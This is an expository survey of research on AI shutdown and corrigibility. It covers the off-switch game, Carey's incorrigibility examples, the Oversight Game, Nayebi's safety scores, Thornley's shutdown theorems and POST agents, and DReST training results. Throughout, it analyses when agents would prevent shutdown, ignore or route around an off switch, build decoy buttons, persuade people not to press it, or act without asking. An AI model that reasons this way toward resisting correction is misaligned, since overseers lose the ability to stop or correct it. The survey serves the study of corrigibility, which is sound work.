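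Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this trade-off with a simulated population of customers. The action's utility is normally distributed across customers, and the agent receives a noisy observation of each customer's utility. The designer can make the agent more uncertain by programming it to overestimate this noise. The average value to customers is highest when the agent's uncertainty matches that of the true Bayesian posterior. Beyond that point, more uncertainty still raises $\Delta$ but lowers the value that the agent produces.

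The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. If only one action is available, an agent that undervalues its evidence can still propose it and let the human decide. An agent with many actions must first choose which one to propose, and the human can veto a poor choice but can't replace it with a better one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as the agent's decisions become more complex.

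"The Off-Switch Game" advises designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In the paper's simulation, the true posterior is known, so the accurate level of uncertainty is easy to determine. A designer who starts from the wrong prior can't check the agent's uncertainty this way, and misspecified beliefs can remove the agent's reason to defer altogether.

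## Conditions under which an uncertain agent stops deferring

In the off-switch game, an agent that is uncertain about what a human wants defers only if it also values the human's answer, trusts it, starts from a sound prior and knows nothing important that the human doesn't. The basic theorem also assumes a single agent, a single decision and free communication. Without these premises, even an agent that wants only what is good for the human may act without permission.

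### Agents that do not value the answer

Good's theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Neth points out that designers might prefer a more cautious agent, and that some cautious agents, such as those that follow Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, refuse free information. Such an agent values an option by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well, and squaring that chance makes the agent cautious.

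Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.2 and −5 with probability 0.8, and the human judges it wrongly 10% of the time. An agent that waits ends up with +10 with probability 0.18, −5 with probability 0.08 and 0 otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser values this at 1.4, so it waits. The chance of avoiding a loss is 0.92 and the chance of a gain is 0.18, so an agent that squares its chances values waiting at

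$$-5 + 5 \times 0.92^2 + 10 \times 0.18^2 \approx -0.44$$

The agent does better by switching itself off, which has a value of 0. It would refuse to ask even if it could hear the answer and then decide for itself, because an approval would persuade it to act, and before asking, it considers the risk of a mistaken approval too great.

This agent at least fails in a safe direction, and it would still be willing to wait for a human who never errs.

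Neth also doubts that advanced agents will be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule, as Good's theorem requires. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows it is a physical system should allow for faults in its reasoning. Any such doubt, however small, makes refusing free information the best choice in some decisions. This objection matters less if the off switch simply cuts the power, since the agent doesn't need to interpret the answer correctly.

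### Answers that may be wrong

Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. In the hotel example, the assistant Rob is 90% confident that Alice wants the expensive room. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Now suppose that Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability $\epsilon$, perhaps because the line is noisy or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

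$$0.9(1-\epsilon) \times 45 + 0.1\,\epsilon \times (-5) = 40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

If the error rate $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%, Rob books without asking. At 2%, asking is worth only 39.7. Even at a lower error rate, Rob would not ask if he were more confident.

Neth accepts the reply that Rob is right to discount an unreliable answer, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But designers wanted uncertain agents because they couldn't write down the correct reward function, and a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down. The same reasoning could lead an agent with a strange prior to carry out, without asking anyone, a plan against climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. This is the more damaging of Neth's objections, since people do make mistakes about what they want and it requires no unusual decision theory.

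### A faulty model, and other places to learn

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, to show how a faulty model can lead an agent to stop deferring. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the agent considers both equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

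The faulty agent is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it prefers the risky action for either value, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ can change its choice. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which causes a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected total, while no outcome in the game is worth more than 2. Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown button:

| Arrangement | What happens | Best expected total for the human |
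|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey the button | The faulty agent ignores it | Negative |
| Programmers hard-code obedience | The human can stop the faulty agent | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, with a route around the button | The faulty agent takes the route | Negative |
| Hard-coded obedience, with a large reward for shutdown | Sound and faulty agents both shut down | 0 |

Carey argues that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something simpler than a correct prior and reward function, such as one small verified module, because people most need the command to work when the rest of the design has failed.

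An agent with a sound prior can also stop deferring if it can learn more cheaply elsewhere. Take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Suppose that asking costs 0.5 because of the delay, and that reading the human's old emails costs 0.1 and reveals the action's value. Asking is worth 5.5, but reading the emails and then deciding alone is worth 5.9. After reading them, the agent has nothing left to learn from the off switch. That does no harm if it has understood the emails. If it has interpreted them through a faulty model, it is now confident and wrong, with no remaining reason to accept correction. (This difficulty is sometimes called the problem of fully updated deference.)

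### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

Garber and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human perfectly rational but give each side private information. In their main example, an AI has some code that will delete files on a human's computer. Only the human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

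| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a human with version 1.0 can't tell which code is involved and expects −1 on average, so they refuse. A human with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The overall average payoff is 1. The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which yields an average of $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have blocked for fear of a crash.

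The AI can always defer, at no loss, if the human knows everything it knows. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. One might therefore expect a better-informed human to receive more deference, but Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
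| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is always to ask, which yields an average of 1. If the human sees the whole number, always asking yields 7/6, but running type A without asking yields 4/3. The AI therefore asks less often when the human knows more. Making the AI less informed can also reduce how often it asks.

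Communication has similarly mixed effects. In the first game, an AI that could report the type of code would lose nothing by always asking, because the human would then run only compatible code, for an average payoff of 2. More generally, always deferring is optimal if the AI can report everything it has observed, and never deferring is optimal if the human can do so. When the AI can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change its best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking. The extra message never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can allow a plan that works only if the AI sometimes acts alone.

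These plans maximise the human's payoff by construction, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. If it doesn't, an AI that bypasses the switch to increase that payoff may be doing harm.

### Two agents with one overseer

Agrawal and colleagues study agents that would each defer if the other were switched off. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can approve or block both. If both campaigns run, the payoff is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each campaign would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to earn −0.48, with a variance of 1 in both cases. The manager is noisily rational, with temperature $\beta = 1$. The table gives the payoff that each agent expects, with agent 1's first:

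| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. But if both wait, agent 1 can gain by acting, and agent 2 then prefers to act too. Both agents acting is the only *pure Nash equilibrium*, a combination of definite choices in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Each agent acts because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

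What matters is an agent's *marginal contribution*, the difference its action makes given what the other agent does. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's contribution is

$$z = (0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$$

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32 if the two earnings are independent. Under the Gaussian threshold, it waits only if the mean is at most half the variance, which is 0.16 here, so agent 1 does not wait. When it was on its own, its mean of 0.48 was just below the threshold of 0.5.

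Additive payoffs are the exception because the other agent's earnings cancel. If running both campaigns earns $u_1 + u_2$, agent 1 contributes $u_1$ whatever agent 2 does. The manager's odds of allowing campaign 1 also stay the same, because

$$\frac{e^{(u_1+u_2)/\beta}}{e^{u_2/\beta}} = e^{u_1/\beta}$$

When the agents' contributions are additive, each agent faces the same choice as it would alone, so agents that defer individually also defer together. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge". A bonus of 0.15 for running both campaigns raises the mean contribution of an agent with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1 to 0.55, which is enough to make it act. An agent with a mean of 0.2 would still wait, so a small departure from additivity matters only for agents already near the threshold. Joint deference also fails only if the manager can make mistakes. If the manager always chose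 the best combination, waiting would never be worse than acting for either agent.

### Costly messages and incomplete preferences

In the basic game, asking carries no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues add one in a *signalling game*, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player acts on it. The human first reports some preferences, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The robot estimates the human's utility from these reports and then decides whether to propose a new recipe, cook it without asking or do nothing.

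If there is any penalty for asking, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects to gain more than the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for asking.

In each of 1,000 simulated cases, a robot learned a utility function from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only their best estimate of the function never deferred, while robots that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did.

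A person's preferences may also be incomplete. Someone might care about both taste and health without any fixed rate of exchange between them. If a recipe improves taste by 3 and worsens health by 2, neither cooking it nor keeping the old recipe is better on both counts. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when a rational human has several utilities and the robot is uncertain about them, no alternative dominates deferring. This is weaker than the original result, because an option that nothing dominates need not be the one the robot picks. (Here the human's preferences are incomplete, whereas Thornley's proposal makes the agent's own preferences incomplete.)

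### Repeated decisions

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the problem to many steps. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. The agent chooses to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or oversee. The human can replace the proposed action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

Their main theorem assumes a *Markov potential game*. This means that there is a single function $\Phi$ such that, whenever one player changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The human's value is then $\Phi$ plus a term $U^H$ that depends only on the agent's policy. A second assumption is that $U^H$ doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting in some state. For such a switch,

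$$\Delta V^{AI} = \Delta\Phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta V^{H} = \Delta\Phi + \Delta U^{H} \ge \Delta\Phi$$

Under these two assumptions, if acting instead of asking doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's value either. Both assumptions hold if the agent and the human have the same reward, but the conclusion is then trivial.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask when it should. Suppose the proposed action is unsafe, with a shared penalty of 50, and that asking and overseeing each cost 0.1. Counting only this step, the shared payoffs are:

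| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is by far the best when the agent asks and the human oversees. But it is also an equilibrium for the agent to act and the human to trust, because a player who deviates alone loses 0.1 without preventing the unsafe action. If the human trusts, an agent that switches from asking to acting raises both players' values by 0.1, which is consistent with the theorem, but the unsafe action still goes ahead.

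Overman and Bayati prove that, if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair uses the least oversight and is stable against changes that keep it safe. Standard learning methods converge to an equilibrium, but not necessarily that one. In their experiments, the players learned to coordinate. In a grid with lava, violations fell from about 15% to zero. In a second test, two language models with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human on simulated tool-use tasks. The agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. These results are encouraging, but the overseer in the second test was a model trained on the same reward as the agent, and a person is likely to be less cooperative.

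The guarantee weakens if the players' rewards differ. If each reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most $\kappa$, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's return by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 40.

### Rewarding deference directly

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) drops the idea that deference must come from uncertainty about preferences. The agent instead maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with weights chosen so that more important scores take priority. The weights below meet this requirement when task usefulness lies between −1 and 1 and any irreversible step scores −0.5 or lower on impact.

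| Score | How the agent earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise negative | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if other goals remain as attainable as before, otherwise negative | 5 |
| Task | Usefulness to the human | 1 |

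Waiting instead of acting gains 20 points on deference. Acting could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, for a total of 19, and it can't gain anything on switch access because waiting already earns the maximum. In general, if $\alpha_i$ is the weight on score $i$ and $B$ is the largest possible task utility, ensuring that waiting scores higher requires $\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. Similar conditions protect truthfulness and low impact.

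Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, every optimal policy then waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and is otherwise as useful as possible. This holds regardless of what the agent and the human know or how error-prone the human is, so it avoids the problems identified by Neth and by Garber et al. The drawback is that the agent asks about every action, even those that are obviously fine.

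The hard part becomes specifying the scores, which requires reliable measures of whether the switch works, whether statements are true and which side effects matter. As defined, the truthfulness score penalises only false statements, so an agent can leave out information without penalty.

If the agent learns its scores imperfectly, its chance of violating a safety condition is at most

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\Big)\,\varepsilon$$

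Each $\Delta$ is the margin by which a safety score outweighs everything that could compete with it, and $\varepsilon$ combines errors in the learned scores with errors in planning. The weights above give margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ limits the risk to 3.2%. An error that small is demanding when total scores range over 46 points. The error in the learned scores must also be small in every possible history, whereas machine learning usually controls only average error.

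Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that copy themselves, but only under a very restrictive condition. Each margin must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. If the smallest margin is $m$, the definitions require $\alpha_1$ to be at least $2m$ and each of the next three weights to be at least $m$, so $B_{\max}$ exceeds $5m$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/11. On Murphy's reading of discounting, such an agent expects to last about 1.1 steps. The risk bound also contains the sum $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots$, which has one term per round and, at these values of $\gamma$, exceeds 16,000 after five rounds. As stated, the theorem offers little assurance about agents that plan far ahead.

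Nayebi proves that corrigibility of this kind and benefit to the human are logically independent. An agent that always waits can still do harm if the human approves harmful actions, and an agent that disables its off switch can be useful. To guarantee that the human benefits on average, Nayebi also has to assume that the human stops any action expected to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

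The other result concerns agents that an attacker has modified. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves exactly when the program halts, so a method for judging all such agents would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Proofs about particular agents are still possible, and Nayebi shows that a randomised algorithm can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

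## Preference axioms and stochastic dominance in shutdown theorems

Nayebi's guarantee and the off-switch game both start from a particular utility function. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, instead asks what follows from a few conditions on how an agent ranks its options, whatever its goals are. The options are lotteries, and the background is a set of four axioms from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

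- *Completeness:* for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal.
- *Transitivity:* if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence:* mixing X and Y with the same chance of a third lottery doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
- *Continuity:* if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

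An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it maximises expected utility, for some utility function. Some choices don't depend on which function it is. Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes as worst, middle and best, and can choose between these lotteries:

| Lottery | Worst | Middle | Best | Chance of middle or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
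| Z | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

X has a higher chance than Y of the best outcome and a higher chance of at least the middle one, so X *first-order stochastically dominates* Y. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has 1 and the middle has $m$, then X has expected utility $0.5 + 0.3m$ and Y has $0.3 + 0.4m$, so X is better for every $m$ between 0 and 1. Z has expected utility $0.2 + 0.7m$, which is higher than Y's only if $m$ exceeds 1/3 and higher than X's only if $m$ exceeds 3/4, so dominance does not rank Z against X or Y.

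Thornley's first theorem needs only the simplest case of stochastic dominance, in which two lotteries offer the same two prizes and the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the better prize.

### Why a preference about the button leads to action

Thornley's agent faces a shutdown button and has three actions. If it chooses Leave, it expects a press with probability $g$. Prevent lowers this probability to $f$, and Cause raises it to $h$. The actions have no other effects. Let $P$ be the lottery the agent faces after a press, which shuts it down immediately, and $U$ the lottery it faces if nobody presses the button. Subscripts on $P$ and $U$ show which action the agent took first.

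The theorem has six conditions:

1. *Option Set Independence:* the ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. *Backward Induction:* the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out the lottery that each action gives it now.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:* the agent is indifferent between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that differ only in what it tried to do to the button.
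4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:* shifting probability between lotteries that the agent considers equal makes no difference to it.
5. *Transitivity.*
6. *Better Chances:* the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Now suppose that, after some action, the agent prefers $U$ to $P$. The proof takes five steps:

1. The three $P$ lotteries differ only in what the agent did to the button. By conditions 3 and 4, it is indifferent between them. The same is true of the three $U$ lotteries.
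2. By transitivity, an agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ after one action prefers it after all three, so it prefers $U_{\text{Leave}}$ to $P_{\text{Leave}}$.
3. Because $f < g$, Better Chances implies that the agent prefers $fP_{\text{Leave}} + (1-f)U_{\text{Leave}}$ to $gP_{\text{Leave}} + (1-g)U_{\text{Leave}}$.
4. By step 1 and condition 4, it is indifferent between $fP_{\text{Leave}} + (1-f)U_{\text{Leave}}$ and $fP_{\text{Prevent}} + (1-f)U_{\text{Prevent}}$.
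5. By transitivity, it prefers the lottery that Prevent gives to the lottery that Leave gives. Repeating the argument with $h$ in place of $g$ shows that it also prefers Prevent to Cause.

The agent therefore reliably chooses Prevent. If it prefers $P$ to $U$, the same argument in reverse shows that it reliably chooses Cause.

For example, suppose the probabilities of shutdown under Prevent, Leave and Cause are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and that continuing is worth 10 and shutdown 3. Prevent is then worth 9.3, Leave 6.5 and Cause 3.7. If continuing were worth only 3.01, the order would be the same, with values of 3.009, 3.005 and 3.001. A tiny preference for continuing is enough to favor Prevent because Prevent carries no penalty.

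### Why useful agents rarely lack a preference

The first theorem doesn't assume completeness, and it doesn't apply to agents that have no preference between $U$ and $P$. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is *indifferent*, any improvement to one option, however slight, makes it prefer that option. If it has a *preferential gap*, it still has no preference after some improvements.

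Thornley's second theorem applies to agents whose preferences satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it ranks anything better than X above Y and anything worse than X below Y. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, and the rankings then follow from Transitivity.

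Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between zero and five facts before shutdown, in either a short trajectory or a long one. Among trajectories of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, and each short one can tie with at most one long one. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and in each of them it has a reason to interfere with the button. (Utility indifference escapes this by letting the ranking vary with the available options, which violates Option Set Independence.)

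The third theorem deals with interference that has a cost. It describes a trajectory by its utility at each step, ending in "shutdown" if someone presses the button. It assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and *Pareto Indifference*, which means that the agent is indifferent between trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of pressing. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be sequences of utilities, and let $e$ be a positive amount. The theorem covers every case in which the agent is patient in this sense:

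$$\langle a,\, i-e,\, b,\, j+ke,\, c\rangle \ \succ\ \langle a,\, i,\, b,\, j,\, c\rangle \ \succ\ \langle a,\, i+e,\, b,\, j-le,\, c\rangle$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Such an agent would give up $e$ early to gain $ke$ later, and would refuse an extra $e$ early if it cost $le$ later. In every such case, at least one of these holds:

$$\langle a,\, i-e,\, b,\, j+ke,\, c\rangle \succ \langle a,\, i,\, b,\, \text{shutdown}\rangle \quad\text{or}\quad \langle a,\, i,\, b,\, \text{shutdown}\rangle \succ \langle a,\, i+e,\, b,\, j-le,\, c\rangle$$

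This holds because, by completeness, the middle trajectory in the first line is either at least as good as $\langle a, i, b, \text{shutdown}\rangle$, which gives the first result, or worse, which gives the second. So the agent would sacrifice $e$ either to stay on or to be off.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and is indifferent to an extra step with no discoveries before shutdown. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give up all 50 facts to avoid an early button press. A more patient agent accepts smaller values of $k$ and $l$, and would sacrifice more for the same later gain. The theorem covers preferences between trajectories, not actions, so whether an agent can actually influence the button by making such a sacrifice depends on its situation.

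### What a request to shut down changes

One could try to violate the third condition of the first theorem by training agents to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be enough. An agent that loses reward for blocking the button may learn to avoid only that method, and still be willing to build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its aversion might also be too weak to resist an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

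Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. A dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. A request could likewise change an artificial agent's preferences.

First, an urgent request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose an agent values normal operation at 10, a catastrophe at −1,000 and shutdown at 3. If it thinks continuing has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, continuing has an expected value of 8.99. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 1%, the expected value falls to −0.1, and the agent prefers shutdown. All six conditions can still hold, but the theorem now implies that the agent will try to cause the press.

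Second, the request becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so it violates the third condition. Thorstad thinks Thornley's doubts about training such an aversion matter only if the agent is already disposed to ignore emphatic warnings, which is a much stronger assumption than that it won't always do what people want.

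This weakens the theorem as an argument that catastrophe is likely. It is less reassuring as a safety plan, because both effects occur only if the agent already gives some weight to human interests. The first effect also relies on the reasoning of the off-switch game, so it fails if the agent distrusts the human's judgement or has a bad prior. An agent that cares only about making paperclips would update its beliefs and carry on, and Thornley's proposal is meant to cover such agents.

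### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer the chips to plain mint. No set of utilities can represent this pattern, but it is familiar enough. Thornley wants agents to have the same pattern of preferences about shutdown, under a condition called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories):

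- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which it shuts down after different numbers of steps.

In the fact-finding example, the agent would then lack a preference in all 36 pairs, however many facts we added to one side.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent lacks preferences between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley argues that this would not lead it to resist shutdown at random, because real actions never make a trajectory's length certain. A competent agent gives every length some probability whatever it does, because under Bayesian updating no evidence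 could raise a probability of zero. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley calls such options *same-length lotteries*, and POST permits preferences between them.

Two further principles determine what the agent does:

- It has preferences *only* between same-length lotteries. Thornley derives this from POST and three other conditions.
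- If it lacks a preference between several lotteries, it won't pay to shift probability between them. Someone who doesn't mind which flavour a spinning wheel selects has no reason to bribe the shop to bias the wheel.

Together, the two principles imply *Neutrality*. If X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y given each possible length and better given at least one, then the agent always chooses X. To prove this, split each lottery into parts, one for each length. By the first principle, the agent has no preference between parts with different lengths. Moving from X to Y therefore means accepting at least one worse part in return for a shift of probability that the agent doesn't care about, and the second principle rules this out.

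In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| | Total if it runs for one step | Total if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, since it gets one more paperclip by doing so whichever length occurs.

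For the agent never to resist shutdown, there must always be some way of allowing it that is at least as good as resisting given every trajectory length and better given at least one. The agent must also never choose an option when it prefers another available one. Thornley expects the first requirement to hold almost always, because resisting uses up resources. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Several independent ways to shut the agent down would help guard against such cases.

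In another exception, the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. If resisting *and surviving* suggests that it could make 10 paperclips at the second step, then resisting is better given two steps and worse given one, so Neutrality doesn't determine the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. This argument is plausible but informal, and it is not part of the proof.

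Neutrality also does not determine whether the agent should invest. Suppose it can earn \$1 now, or nothing now and \$3 at the second step. Taking the dollar is better if the agent shuts down after one step, and investing is better if it runs for two. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, by assuming that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold among lotteries of any one length and that the agent is trained to treat certain gains at different lengths as equal. The agent then adds up its expected utility given each length and ignores how likely each length is. It invests, because investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down.

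### Money pumps

The classic argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers mint chocolate chip ice cream to plain mint, but has no preference between either of these and pistachio. If it starts with mint chocolate chip, it may swap that for pistachio, and then swap the pistachio for plain mint. An agent that foresaw this might fill in its missing preferences, including those about shutdown.

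Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes present choices depend on past ones. Thornley answers that designers need only know whether an agent can choose this way, and it plainly can. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences among same-length lotteries, so if Thornley is right about real choices, the agent won't meet these trades after training.

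A more serious difficulty is that neutral agents violate independence, as Thornley acknowledges. Take these three lotteries:

| Lottery | Total if it runs for one step | Total if it runs for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (probability 0.8) | 6 (probability 0.2) |
| Y | 1 (probability 0.2) | 5 (probability 0.8) |
| Z | – | 1 (probability 1) |

The agent prefers X to Y. If a coin toss decides whether it gets its chosen lottery or Z, the average given two steps is $(0.1 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 1)/0.6 \approx 1.83$ for choosing X and $(0.4 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 1)/0.9 \approx 2.78$ for choosing Y. The agent therefore prefers Y before the toss, but wants to switch to X if the toss doesn't give it Z.

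Y is the lottery that usually keeps the agent running. An agent that could commit before the toss would commit to resisting shutdown after good news. Utility indifference had a similar flaw, in that it encouraged an agent to build an arm that pressed the shutdown button after bad news.

Thornley's main reply is that such commitments use resources. With equal weight on the two lengths, a commitment that lowered every total by more than about 0.47 would not be worthwhile in this example. Thornley adds that an agent would choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice easily. These predictions are reasonable, but software that acts on a condition can take very few resources to write, so I don't expect resource use alone to prevent the problem.

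### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so ordinary training gives an agent no reason to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme that does, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same small grid many times, collecting coins, and can't remember its earlier runs. In each grid, it can press a button that delays shutdown. On run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

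$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one.

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, the multiplier on the second run is 0.949 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.054 if it switches. Always switching would be best, but an agent without memory can't do that. Its best policy is to toss a coin on every run, for an average multiplier of 1.001. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises expected return over more than one run gets the highest possible score on two measures:

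- *Neutrality* (a score, distinct from the condition above) is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, $-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l)$. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split.
- *Usefulness* is the expected fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it chose.

The original experiments trained tabular agents in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids of up to five by five squares, and tested them on 200 grids with unfamiliar designs. A later post on the project, with the same title, adds two small language models, which chose among short and long ways of doing tasks such as writing a policy memo. The table compares DReST with ordinary coin rewards for PPO and A2C,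 and with no extra training for the language models.

| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

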